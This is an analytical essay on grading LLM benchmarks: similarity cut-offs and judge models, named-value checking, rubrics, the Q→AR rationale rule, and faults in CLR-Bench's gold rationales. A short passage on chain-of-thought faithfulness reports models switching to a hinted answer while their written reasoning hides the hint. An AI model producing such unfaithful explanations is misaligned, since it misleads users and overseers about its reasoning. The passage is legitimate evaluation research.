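CLR-Bench marks open-ended answers in two stages. It first uses RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, to measure how similar each answer is to the answer key. Answers that score above 0.90 count as correct. The rest go to GPT-4o, which suggests a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 for experts to verify.

Similar sentences can have opposite meanings. According to the key for the router item, a local copy of the forwarding table allows lookups "without invoking the centralized routing processor". An answer that replaced "without" with "by" would be wrong but probably still score above the 0.90 cut-off. Answers above the cut-off get no second check, so nobody would notice the mistake. The cut-off may also be less strict than it sounds, because similarity scores from models like RoBERTa tend to be high even for loosely related texts.

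The printed template for GPT-4o's marking instructions includes the tested model's answer and the answer key but not the question, so GPT-4o can't determine which details the question required.

CLR-Bench's open-ended results look wrong. GPT-4o scored 34.01% on open-ended questions, below the 36.43% of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. The gap could be due to chance, but GPT-4o should have been far ahead. It beat Llama 2 7B by 54.29% to 19.05% on fill-in-blank questions, and on SciBench, GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4o, got about 34% right while the chat version of Llama 2 7B got about 1%. Among the 40 models tested on CLR-Bench, GPT-4o ranked first or joint first on multiple-choice, true-or-false and fill-in-blank questions, but 36th on open-ended ones.

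A problem with the marking is much more likely than GPT-4o being bad at explaining computer science. GPT-4o may have written longer answers than the short keys, which would make its answers less similar to them and give the judge more to mark down. The program may also have failed to read some of GPT-4o's answers.

The half mark may also be part of the problem. Dong and colleagues define it as "partially correct but lacks completeness or includes incorrect information", which fits almost any answer to a "discuss" question. A model that earned half a mark on every open-ended item would score 50%, higher than 35 of the 40 models. In GraphRAG-Bench, all twelve systems scored between 50.00% and 56.13% on these items. If most answers get half a mark, the score hardly separates good answers from mediocre ones. Publishing how many answers received each mark would show whether most did.

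### Checking named values

*Classroom Final Exam* found a more reliable way to grade long solutions whose result is a number or formula. Experts list each value that the problem asks for, with its name, type, description and correct value. A judge model then looks for those values in the response and checks them.

One of the problems is about a heavy block of mass *M* that slides towards a much lighter puck of mass *m*, with a wall a distance *L* beyond the puck. The puck bounces back and forth between the block and the wall, gradually slowing the block until it turns around. The question asks how close the block gets to the wall if all the collisions are elastic, meaning that they conserve kinetic energy. The marking takes three steps:

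1. An expert records the variable *x*, the type "formula", the description "the minimum distance between the block and the wall" and the value *L*√(*m*/*M*).
2. The judge model reads the question and the response and extracts the response's value for *x*. Its instructions for this step don't include the correct value. If the response doesn't give a value, the judge writes "null".
3. The judge compares the extracted formula with *L*√(*m*/*M*). It should accept equivalent forms, such as *L*√*m*/√*M*.

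This method is good at catching solutions with a single error. At each collision between the puck and the block, the puck's distance from the wall multiplied by the speed at which it then moves away from the block is the same. At the first collision this product is *Lv*₀, where *v*₀ is the block's initial speed. At the closest point, the puck has nearly all the energy and a speed of *v*₀√(*M*/*m*), so *x* = *L*√(*m*/*M*). After the first collision the puck moves at about 2*v*₀ relative to the ground, so a model that mistakenly used this speed would get 2*L*√(*m*/*M*). The rest of its solution could match the instructor's almost line by line, and a judge comparing the two might overlook the extra factor of 2.

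To test the method, experts marked Gemini 3 Flash's answers to the 305 text-only problems. The researchers then checked three ways of using a judge model against the experts' marks. The counts below are averages over repeated runs.

| What the judge compares | Agreement with experts | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted values with correct values | 98.03% | 1.25 | 4.75 | −1.1 points |
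| Full response with correct values | 96.72% | 8.5 | 1.5 | +2.3 points |
| Full response with full solution | 89.67% | 20.5 | 11 | +3.1 points |

Gemini's published score implies that about 120 of its answers were wrong. Comparing full solutions therefore let through about one in six wrong answers, while checking extracted values let through about one in a hundred. The researchers suggest that many correct intermediate steps and fluent writing can lead a judge to accept a wrong result.

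Most of the improvement comes from replacing the full solution with a short list of correct values. Extraction reduces false passes further but marks a few more correct answers wrong. One cause may be the judge's instructions to remove units from numbers before comparing them. A response of "100 cm" would become 100 and fail to match a key of 1 metre.

### Judge models and answer matching

A judge model that has a reference answer only needs to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Without one, it has to work out the right answer itself. Chandak, Goel and colleagues measured the difference in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), using hard competition mathematics problems whose answers a program can mark reliably. DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the program was 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it, on a scale similar to Cohen's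 kappa. Even the very small Qwen3-1.7B reached 0.97 with the reference.

They also removed the answer options from questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA and had people grade models' free-text answers. When recent judge models were given the reference answer, their grades agreed with the human grades about as well as the human grades agreed with each other. When DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini graded without the reference answer, over 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked as correct.

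These results apply only to questions with a single right answer. Chandak and colleagues dropped more than half of the questions because they were too vague without their options or had several right answers. CLR-Bench's item that asks which option "best describes the concept of monotonicity" would need a new stem if its options were removed.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found that the reference answer still matters for newer judges. Six judges, versions of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, marked answers to questions from Taiwanese national exams. On twelve of the questions, Lin first removed the detailed marking criteria and then the official answer, where one existed. The judges' reliability, on a scale where 1 means they are interchangeable, was 0.880 with both, 0.888 with the official answer alone and 0.628 with neither. Removing the official answers also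 raised marks by 7.4% of the maximum. More expensive judges were no more reliable on the full set of questions. No person marked the answers, so the judges could have been consistently wrong. Judges that depend this heavily on the official answer will also repeat any mistakes in it.

Judge models can err in either direction. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that one judge model had a false-pass rate of 33.6% and a false-fail rate of 16.2% on a set of mathematics problems. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests legal questions, the judge was too strict, passing 62.1% of GPT-4o's answers while people passed 72.0%. The judge's score was almost ten points too low even though the judge and the people agreed on 88.3% of the answers.

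If experts mark a sample of the answers, a builder can correct for this. Let *f* be the share of wrong answers that the judge passes and *g* the share of right answers that it fails. Then

corrected score = (score − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *g*).

In *Beyond Case Law*, *f* is 3.2% and *g* is 15%, and the formula corrects 62.1% to 72.0%. The correction works for other models only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on their answers, so the sample should include answers from several models.

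Recent judge models can be accurate enough to need little correction. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of answers from four leading models. It ranked the models in the same order as the annotators did, and its scores were 1.4 points too high on average. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), three judge models graded six chatbots' free-text answers to 150 questions, and all three produced the same ranking.

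Agreement seems to be lower for explanations. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) compared a judge with an expert on 100 answers, each marked from 0 to 5. Weighted kappa, which counts a near miss as partial agreement, was 0.655. This study is probably the closest comparison to CLR-Bench's open-ended items.

A builder should also test the judge on answers that obviously deserve zero or full marks. *Checking the Checkers* reports that some older judges often accepted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase as a correct answer. On average, Llama 3 70B wrongly passed 80.6% of such answers, and OpenAI's o1 wrongly passed 6.0%. In Lin's main experiment, the judges always gave an empty answer sheet zero and gave the official answers an average of 99% of full marks.

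### Rubrics for questions with no single answer

Some questions have many right answers that a program can check. If a question asks for a graph with a cycle, the program can look for a cycle, and if it asks for a function, the program can run the code on test cases. Both methods are better than comparing the answer with a single reference answer.

For most "discuss" questions, the builder needs a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain and how many points each part is worth. A rubric for the router item could give one point for saying that each input port looks up the destination itself and another for saying that this avoids a bottleneck at the central processor. Grading with a rubric is similar to checking named values, except that the judge has to recognise an idea.

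LLM judges often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each made 2,793 such decisions about reports from three research systems. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.65 for the weakest system and 0.40 for the strongest. Judges may be least reliable when a benchmark has to separate good answers from very good ones.

Wording a rubric more clearly doesn't necessarily help. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric that caused judges to disagree. The judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people. Some criteria also don't apply to the answer being graded. In *RAR^2* (2026), experts judged this to be true of 13% to 15% of the criteria they checked.

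Errors on individual criteria can partly cancel out in a model's total. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and models mark legal answers, includes a Chinese benchmark with over 12,000 criteria written by experts. The benchmark's judge had a kappa of 0.59 with experts on individual criteria, but its ranking of the models correlated at 0.80 with the experts' ranking.

Human marks aren't a firm standard for this kind of question either. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the highest and lowest marks that reviewers gave the same solution differed by 23.9 points on average. The judge's marks fell within this spread, and its average mark was almost identical to the reviewers' average. But its marks for the correctness of the result correlated with human marks at 0.76 on solutions written by people and only 0.62 on those written by models. Builders should therefore test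 the judge on models' answers, even if they already have marked student exams.

Essays may be a poor choice for a benchmark even with a detailed rubric. In Lin's study, which used a 26-level rubric, the six models' average essay marks differed by at most 4% of the maximum mark. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart.

A builder can avoid many of these problems by asking a narrower question. Instead of writing "discuss" in the router item, the builder could ask which component would have to handle every lookup if the input ports had no copies of the forwarding table. A judge can easily check responses against the correct answer, the central routing processor. But the new question gives away part of the reasoning, because the test-taker no longer has to realise that the copies prevent a bottleneck.

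## Grading the explanation as well as the answer

A narrow question is easy to mark, but a model can answer it correctly by luck or through bad reasoning. Dong and colleagues therefore asked for a rationale on every CLR-Bench item. They argue that a model can use the options to find the right choice without understanding the question, and that its explanation would show this.

In one of their printed examples, GPT-4o correctly answered that a complete binary tree with 20 nodes has 5 nodes at level 4, but explained that 2⁴ is 16 and "the last 4 nodes are distributed across levels 0-3". Those levels actually hold 15 nodes, leaving 5 for level 4. A student who wrote this explanation would get full marks on an answer-only test and could easily go wrong on a tree of a different size.

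Xiao and colleagues have another reason for grading rationales. People who use a model to study want to know why an answer is right, and patients want to know why they should take a medicine. An explanation can help them even if it reveals nothing about how the model found the answer.

### Rationales, worked solutions and the model's own process

A rationale gives reasons to think an answer is right, while a worked solution gives the steps that lead to it. For the tree, a rationale might be that levels 0 to 3 are full and the remaining nodes must be at level 4. A worked solution would show the arithmetic. *Classroom Final Exam* points out that the explanations in existing benchmarks often only justify the answer, so they provide no intermediate results to check a model against.

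Neither of these is necessarily the process that produced a model's answer, because that process takes place in the model's internal calculations. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes this definition, from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in one of its prompts.

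One way to test faithfulness is to add a misleading hint to a question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure in which the model switches to the hinted answer, but its written reasoning hardly changes and never mentions the hint. The reasoning may look convincing, but it isn't what changed the answer. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), reordering the options of a multiple-choice question can also influence a model without leaving a trace in its reasoning.

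In other tests, researchers remove the written reasoning, replace it with meaningless filler or insert a mistake, then see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't need the written reasoning, although it might instead have corrected an inserted mistake.

Evidence on whether models' written reasoning is faithful is mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after reaching an answer, but also that their reasoning tends to be faithful when it is needed to reach the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though the study used only one kind of hint, on MMLU. The effect of model size is unclear. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that early tests found more unfaithful reasoning in larger models,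 while *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports the opposite.

A model's explanation is most likely to reflect its reasoning when the question requires a long calculation, because the model probably needs the written steps. Many CLR-Bench items instead ask for a definition or a single fact. The required format puts the rationale before the answer, so a model can use it, but a strong model could usually answer these items without it.

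It is safer to treat a rationale score as a measure of how well the model can explain the answer. This is useful because a model that can explain why a router copies its forwarding table has knowledge that a guesser lacks. But an explanation, good or bad, doesn't prove how the model reached its answer.

### The Q→AR rule

CLR-Bench gives each rationale a mark, *R*, of 0, 0.5 or 1. The marking has the same two stages as for open-ended answers. Dong and colleagues then combine *R* with the mark for the answer, *A*, as follows:

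| | Rationale right | Rationale half right | Rationale wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Answer wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

If *A* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the whole table reduces to

AR = *R*(1 + *A*) / 2.

The combined score is the rationale score, *R*, when the answer is right and half of *R* when it is wrong. A right answer therefore earns nothing if its rationale scores zero.

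This means the combined score can be higher than the answer score. On fill-in-blank items, Qwen2.5-7B got 40% for answers but 45% for answers and rationales together. It filled in 42 of the 105 blanks correctly, which could earn at most 42 combined points, but it earned 47.25. At least 5.25 points must have come from good explanations of answers marked wrong. Exact matching probably contributed, since a model can lose the answer mark for writing "tf" and still explain the term well. The combined score on blanks was higher than the answer score for 33 of the 40 models.

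The gap between the two scores, which Dong and colleagues treat as evidence that models "guess", can't be a rate of guessing because it is negative (−5%) for Qwen2.5-7B on fill-in-the-blank questions.

The gap is hard to interpret even when it is positive. GPT-4 Turbo got 179 of the 217 multiple-choice items right and earned 112.25 combined points. It could have earned that total with no completely wrong explanations for its right answers, if 45 of those explanations were fully right, 134 were half right, and one wrong answer earned a quarter point. It could also have earned it with as many as 85 completely wrong explanations for right answers. An explanation can be marked half right because it is incomplete or because it is partly incorrect, so many of the lost points may just reflect missing detail.

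The gap also isn't larger where guessing is more likely to succeed. If GPT-4 Turbo guessed blindly on every item it couldn't solve, we would expect about 13 lucky guesses alongside its 38 wrong multiple-choice answers, assuming four options per item, and about 114 alongside its 114 wrong true-or-false answers. But when the rationales counted, its score fell by 31 percentage points on multiple-choice items and by only 14 on true-or-false items.

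### Where GPT-4 Turbo lost its points

The best-known result from CLR-Bench is GPT-4 Turbo's fall from 63.31% for answers to 39.00% for answers and rationales. The scores by question type show where the 24.3 points went:

| Question type | Answer points | Combined points | Points lost | Contribution to the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 123.5 | 23.5 | 100 | 9.8 |
| Multiple-choice | 179 | 112.25 | 66.75 | 6.6 |
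| True-or-false | 202 | 156.25 | 45.75 | 4.5 |
| Multi-select | 87 | 51 | 36 | 3.5 |
| Fill-in-blank | 53 | 54 | −1 | −0.1 |
| All | 644.5 | 397 | 247.5 | 24.3 |

Open-ended items make up 26% of the benchmark but account for 40% of the fall. Lucky guessing is an especially poor explanation for their share of the fall, because they have no options to guess from.

A more likely explanation is a fault in the scoring. The published rule covers only right and wrong answers, although open-ended and multi-select answers can also earn half a mark. Putting *A* = 0.5 into the formula would give a half-right answer with a half-right rationale 0.375 points. But all 80 combined scores that Dong and colleagues published for these two types correspond to totals that are multiples of 0.25. If the program had awarded 0.375, about half of the totals should have been odd multiples of 0.125.

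GraphRAG-Bench's scores suggest what may have happened instead, because Xiao and colleagues also published the rationale score by itself. These are the results for GPT-4o mini without retrieval:

| Question type | Answer | Rationale | Combined | Combined as a share of rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 81.11% | 55.07% | 50.92% | 92% |
| True-or-false | 75.95% | 58.23% | 53.40% | 92% |
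| Fill-in-blank | 74.29% | 64.76% | 53.33% | 82% |
| Multi-select | 76.68% | 54.50% | 39.19% | 72% |
| Open-ended | 52.23% | 49.26% | 9.76% | 20% |

Under CLR-Bench's rule, the combined score can't be less than half of the rationale score (*R*), since a response with a wrong answer still gets half of *R*. On open-ended items, though, the combined score is only a fifth of the rationale score. That share is 92% for the two question types that allow no half marks for answers and lower for the three that do.

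A program that gave zero combined points to every half-right answer would produce this pattern. For example, GPT-4o mini's open-ended answer score is consistent with 30 right answers, 221 half-right ones and 18 wrong ones. If the half-right answers got zero, only the other 48 of its 269 rationales could earn any points.

CLR-Bench probably has the same fault. Under the published rule, GPT-4 Turbo could score 8.74% on open-ended items only if its rationales averaged 17.5% or less, yet GPT-4o mini's averaged 49% on what are very probably the same questions. Open-ended items account for the largest part of GPT-4 Turbo's fall, and if the fault is there, much of that part has nothing to do with the model's explanations. Without those items, its score still drops a lot, from 69.6% to 49.9%, but the multi-select part may have the same problem.

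### Who wrote the gold rationales

The rest of the fall depends on the quality of the gold rationales. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o draft them for experts to revise, and told it to use fewer than 20 words for true-or-false items and fewer than 40 for the others. Xiao and colleagues call GraphRAG-Bench's rationales "expert-crafted" and say they set out every step of the logic. If Xiao and colleagues reused CLR-Bench's rationales along with its questions, GPT-4o also drafted those rationales in GraphRAG-Bench.

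Forty words is very little for a multiple-choice rationale, which should explain why the correct option is right and why each of the others is wrong. That leaves about ten words per option. The gold rationale for the monotonicity item doesn't discuss the wrong options at all, so a model that follows the requirements in full is compared with a reference that doesn't.

For some open-ended items, the rationale adds almost nothing to the answer. For example, the gold rationale for the router item repeats the two points in its answer key, local lookups and no central bottleneck, in slightly different words, so grading both means marking the same content twice.

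For closed questions, the drafting prompts include the correct answer from the answer key and an instruction for GPT-4o to explain why it is correct. If the key is wrong, GPT-4o will probably write the kind of persuasive explanation that misleads reviewers.

GPT-4o was one of the 40 models tested and also helped grade the rationales, so it may have had an advantage. On true-or-false items, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo both got 202 answers right, but GPT-4o had a combined score of 57.52%, compared with GPT-4 Turbo's 49.45%. If GPT-4o's wording was closer to the gold rationales, that could explain some of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from a different company, scored 56.09% with 200 right answers.

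### Two gold rationales that are wrong

Dong and colleagues print several examples of what they call guessing, in which GPT-4o gave the right answer with a supposedly incorrect or incomplete rationale. In two of them, GPT-4o's explanation looks right and the gold rationale looks wrong.

One question is about turning a database design into a table. An entity, such as "employee", has five attributes, three of which form its primary key, the combination of values that identifies each row. The entity also has a one-to-many relationship with itself, as when one employee manages several others. The task is to choose how many attributes the table should have. The options are 4, 5, 6 and "None of the above", and the last is marked correct in the answer key.

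GPT-4o's explanation gives the table eight attributes, a number that isn't among the options. According to the gold rationale, the table keeps its five attributes and the relationship adds none. That would make 5 the correct option, so the rationale contradicts the benchmark's answer key.

Standard teaching material supports GPT-4o. In slides for their database textbook, Elmasri and Navathe (2007) represent a one-to-many relationship by adding the primary key from the "one" side to the table on the "many" side. *Model Transformation*, a course page from DePaul University, applies its version of this rule to relationships within a single table. The example in *Advanced ER Mapping*, a set of database notes, adds a column to the employee table for the manager's employee number.

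If the primary key has several columns, the table needs a copy of each. In an example from Oracle's *The Java EE 5 Tutorial*, a part number and a revision number together identify a machine part, and the program uses two more columns to record which larger part it belongs to. With a three-column key, the table needs three more columns, so the total is 5 + 3 = 8. A designer could instead store the relationship in a separate table and keep the original at five columns, but then 5 would again be the correct option.

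The other example is the fill-in-the-blank item on Knuth's algorithm, where the answer key gives 40 for an array of 100 elements. GPT-4o also answered 40, by choosing the largest of Knuth's intervals (1, 4, 13, 40, 121 and so on) below 100.

The first step in the gold rationale is to halve the length of the array, which gives 50. The next is the claim that starting with 40 "ensures it covers the entire array" because the interval halves each time. Halving 40 gives 20, 10 and 5, none of which is in Knuth's sequence. *ITEC324*, a set of course notes from Radford University, treats halving and Knuth's sequence as separate methods.

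Sources do disagree about where Knuth's sequence should start:

- *Algorithms Part 1*, a lecture transcript, uses the largest interval below the number of elements, as GPT-4o did. This gives 40.
- The programs in *Shell java* and *ITEC324* increase the interval until it reaches or passes a third of the array's length, which also gives 40.
- *Shell Sort*, a tutorial that attributes its rule to Knuth, finds the first interval that is at least 100, which is 121, and goes back two steps to 13.

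GPT-4o's explanation correctly derives 40 from a rule that people teach, but no version of Knuth's rule supports the gold rationale.

In both cases, the judge would probably have marked GPT-4o down even though it was right. The prompt for rationales, like the one for open-ended answers, leaves out the question. It also leaves out the answer key, so the judge couldn't have seen that the database rationale contradicts the key.

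Two examples are too few to estimate the error rate among 1,018 gold rationales. Dong and colleagues also chose them from cases where GPT-4o's rationale seemed wrong. A wrong gold rationale makes a good explanation look faulty, so gold rationales are probably wrong more often in those cases than in the whole set.

Sometimes missing context makes it unclear which rationale is right. One item asks whether an attacker who has collected a server's initial sequence numbers can use them to open many connections. GPT-4o explained that the server first needs a valid connection request, which is true of an ordinary server. The gold rationale is that the numbers carry a timestamp and expire. This makes sense if the server uses SYN cookies, a defence in which it stores nothing about the first request and encodes what it needs in the sequence number. The item doesn't mention SYN cookies, so nothing in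 it would lead a model to discuss them.

A builder who wants to grade rationales should give the judge the question and the key, and have experts write a rubric for each rationale before seeing a model's draft. It is also better to publish the answer and rationale scores separately, with a count of each combination of marks, so readers can see how many right answers came with completely wrong explanations.

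A follow-up question can be even more informative. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more consistent, describes testing faithfulness by changing something the model called decisive in its reasoning and checking whether the new answer matches what that reasoning implies. GPT-4o's rule for Knuth's intervals implies that an array of 130 elements should start at 121. If GPT-4o answered 65, it would not be following its own rule.

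### Testing the steps of a solution

In *Classroom Final Exam*, a language model splits each instructor's solution into small questions with checkable answers, and experts review them. Grading therefore doesn't depend on the tested model's explanation. For the problem about the block and the puck, one question could be how fast the puck is moving when the block is closest to the wall, with the answer *v*₀√(*M*/*m*). Text-only solutions have 10.7 steps on average, and those with images have 11.7.

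The researchers used these steps to study the problems that Gemini 3 Flash had got wrong. They first tested it on each step separately, giving it the original problem, the earlier steps with their correct answers, and the question for the current step. It answered most steps of the text-only problems correctly about 80% to 90% of the time, and the results for problems with images were similar.

They conclude that an inability to do individual steps isn't the main reason for the failures. But an error rate of 10% to 20% is high for a long solution. If a solution has 11 steps and mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get all of them right only 31% of the time. At 80%, this drops to 9%. Errors on individual steps could therefore still account for many of the failures.

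The researchers then tested how much help the model needed to reach the final answer. They gave it the problem with one of four kinds of help:

- all the steps up to a certain point, with their answers
- the same steps as questions only
- a single step with its answer
- a single step as a question only

Giving the model intermediate questions with their answers consistently helped more than giving the questions alone, especially for steps in the middle of a solution, which often combine several earlier results. One question with its answer helped nearly as much as a long series of questions without answers, while one question alone helped little. So the model's main difficulty was getting intermediate results right, even when it was told what to calculate.

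Some of this benefit is unavoidable, because an answer from late in the solution leaves the model with less to do. The researchers also ran this diagnosis only on Gemini 3 Flash, so other models may fail for different reasons.

They suggest that models also make more mistakes because their solutions are too long. On text-only problems, the model's solutions averaged 12.2 steps, 14% more than the instructors'. The evidence for this explanation is weaker. The published averages imply that the model used about 1.7 extra steps on the problems it failed and 1.3 on those it solved, so its solutions tended to be long even when it succeeded. A wordy solution may also be easier to split into many steps.

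Testing steps is much more informative than comparing two short explanations, but it requires problems with clear intermediate results. A question about a concept such as monotonicity has no chain of values to check. To test that concept, a builder could give the model a few facts and the conclusions that follow from them, add a new fact, and ask which conclusions still hold.

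## Do question types measure different kinds of reasoning?

CLR-Bench and GraphRAG-Bench use five question types because their builders believe that each type tests something different. Their argument has three steps:

1. Each question type calls for a different mental operation.
2. Differences between a model's scores on the types show how well it performs those operations.
3. A benchmark with several types therefore measures reasoning more fully than a benchmark with one.

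Xiao and colleagues are the most explicit about the operations. They match each type in GraphRAG-Bench to an ability:

| Question type | Ability it is meant to test |
|---|---|
| Fill-in-blank | Producing a precise term that fits its context |
| Multiple-choice | Telling the right answer from similar but wrong ones |
| Multi-select | Combining evidence from several linked concepts |
| True-or-false | Checking facts, using logical inference |
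| Open-ended | Combining knowledge from several subfields in a long, structured answer |

These descriptions are partly true, since a test-taker with options can compare them or work backwards by trying each one in an equation. But they fit the printed CLR-Bench items poorly. The open-ended question about a tree with 20 nodes requires a short calculation on one small topic. The multi-select question about malware requires four separate judgements, with no chain of concepts to follow.

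Students don't seem to change their methods much either. Bennett, Berger and colleagues (1996), in *Differences in Strategies*, gave students the same SAT word problems with and without answer options, and the students mostly used similar methods for both. Even without options, they often estimated an answer and checked it against the problem, which is usually thought of as a multiple-choice strategy.

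### Classifying questions by what they demand

Teachers more often classify questions by the thinking they require. The best-known scheme is Bloom's taxonomy, whose revised version has six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Defining a term is at the lowest level, and designing something new is at the highest.

A single question type can cover several Bloom levels. EduQG consists entirely of multiple-choice questions from OpenStax textbooks. Of the 903 that came with Bloom labels, 660 were at "remember", 114 at "understand", 110 at "apply" and 19 at "analyse". None were at the top two levels, probably because Hadifar and colleagues had removed mathematical and opinion-based questions from the dataset.

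Linguists wrote each question in two forms, such as "How could Spaniards obtain encomiendas?" and "Spaniards could obtain encomiendas ___". (An encomienda was a legal right to native labour.) Both forms have the same answer options and require the same knowledge, so filling in the blank doesn't require a new kind of reasoning.

Questions of any type can test easy recall or multi-step reasoning, even on the same topic. Take a cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of data from a slower main memory. Suppose checking the cache takes 2 nanoseconds, the cache has the data 95% of the time, and fetching the data from main memory otherwise takes another 100 nanoseconds.

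| Question type | Recall | Several steps of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | Which of these defines a cache's hit rate? | Is the average access time 5, 7, 51 or 97 ns? |
| True-or-false | The hit rate is the share of requests that the cache can answer. | The average access time is under 6 ns. |
| Fill-in-blank | The share of requests that a cache can answer is its ___. | The average access time is ___ ns. |
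| Open-ended | Explain what a hit rate is. | Would halving the miss rate or halving the cache's own access time help more? |

The average is 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 7 ns. Each wrong option is the result of a likely mistake: leaving out the cache-check time (5), simply averaging 2 and 100 (51), or swapping the hit and miss rates (97). The two multiple-choice questions have the same chance level and marking, but only one requires a calculation.

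A question's Bloom level also depends on the test-taker. The cache problem changes from an "apply" question to a "remember" question if a model saw it with its solution in training. Labelling takes little work with a language model, which Lee and colleagues used to assign Bloom levels to their end-of-chapter questions, but experts should check a sample of the labels.

*C2RBench* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts 1,115 Chinese tasks by the number of reasoning steps, with levels of 3 to 6, 7 to 11, and 12 or more. The tasks include single-answer, multi-answer and open-ended questions, and a level can contain more than one type. However, the number of steps depends on how finely someone divides the solution, and a model may solve the task differently.

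For SciBench, Wang and colleagues worked from mistakes instead. Two college students marked where GPT-3.5 had gone wrong in 112 solutions, and the researchers, with help from GPT-4, condensed the notes into ten skills:

- breaking a problem into parts
- identifying assumptions
- spatial perception
- causal reasoning
- deducing solutions from the given information
- abstract reasoning
- scientific literacy
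- converting solution steps into code
- logical reasoning
- calculation

All ten come from problems of a single type, in which the test-taker has to produce a number.

The skills overlap, and sorting mistakes by missing skill is unreliable. GPT-3.5 sorted the mistakes on the larger set of problems, and human checkers discarded about 20% of its classifications. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 to reason step by step, calculation fell from 29.0% of its errors to 13.6%, while causal reasoning rose from 18.3% to 32.2%. Its causal reasoning did not necessarily get worse, because each wrong solution counts towards only one missing skill. A solution with both faults could move from the calculation group to the causal reasoning group once the arithmetic was right.

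The simplest classification separates knowledge from reasoning. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang and colleagues define knowledge retrieval as recalling information with little or no change, and reasoning as deriving something new through steps such as inference, calculation or comparison. They treat the two as ends of a continuum because most tasks need both.

They also found signs of the difference inside models, using only multiple-choice questions. They trained a simple classifier to predict the right option from a model's internal state just before it answered. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the classifier beat always choosing the most common option by 69 percentage points on SciQ (science questions that mostly need recall), but by only 11 on MathQA (mathematics problems). The model's internal state apparently already contained many of the science answers, while the mathematical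 ones still had to be worked out. The gap was much smaller between the other two benchmarks they tested, a biomedical one (22 points) and a logical one (18 points), and differences in the wrong options may explain part of it.

### Why scores by type can't isolate the type

The 40 models tested on CLR-Bench averaged 62% on multiple-choice questions and 32% on fill-in-blank ones. Dong and colleagues conclude that language models "are not good at non-MC questions", but the two types contain different questions and have different chance levels and rules for accepting an answer. Any of these differences could produce a large gap even if models were equally good at choosing and producing answers.

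Even when question types cover the same subject and are marked the same way, a difference in scores can come from a few individual questions. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tests models on Scrum, a method of managing software projects, with 32 questions of each type. Average accuracy was 94.45% on multiple-choice questions, 88.2% on multi-select and 87.5% on true-or-false. The paper attributes the differences to question format. However, the gap between multiple-choice and multi-select is 6.25 points, or two questions out of 32, so two unusually hard or faulty multi-select questions could account for all of it.

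Scores can also change a lot within one question type when the wording changes, even if the reasoning doesn't improve. Song and colleagues wrote true-or-false items about short stories both as questions and as statements. When the right answer was "true", GPT-4o scored 11.67 points higher on the questions, although its reasoning was correct 2 points less often.

### The same question in several formats

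A fair comparison of question types keeps the question stem the same and changes only the answer format. Education researchers call such items stem-equivalent. If the two versions measure the same ability, students who do better than their peers on one should also do better on the other, even if one version is harder for everyone.

Random error keeps scores on two tests of the same ability from correlating perfectly, so researchers have to allow for it. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by √(*r₁* × *r₂*), where *r₁* and *r₂* are the tests' reliabilities. For example, if two tests each have a reliability of 0.8 and their observed correlation is 0.76, the corrected correlation is 0.95.

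Michael Rodriguez's 2003 meta-analysis, *Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items*, combined 56 correlations between multiple-choice and constructed-response scores from 29 studies. When the two formats used the same question stems, the corrected correlation was close to 1. It was lower when the stems differed, particularly if the constructed-response items were essays. Much of the apparent effect of format therefore comes from people writing different questions for different formats.

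An older experiment found a possible exception for language. *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977) reports an experiment in which 199 eighth-graders answered mathematical and verbal items in three formats, two of them multiple-choice. Only two comparisons let the researchers reject the hypothesis that the formats measured the same thing, and both involved verbal items. With so few students, they could easily have missed small differences.

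Large school surveys suggest that format matters little in practice. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) compared multiple-choice and constructed-response questions in PIRLS, an international reading test, and TIMSS, a mathematics test. Scores on both formats had a correlation of about 0.5 with German students' school grades, and the correlations for the two formats differed by only 0.01 in reading and 0.02 in mathematics. In the reading test, constructed-response questions measured very weak and very strong readers more precisely, while multiple-choice questions were more precise near the average. That would be a good reason to use both formats in a benchmark for models of very different strength.

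Question format makes some difference to how students perform. Hadifar and colleagues cite an analysis of 8 million students' scores in which boys tended to do better on multiple-choice questions and girls on open-ended ones. The gap could reflect writing skill or willingness to guess as much as reasoning.

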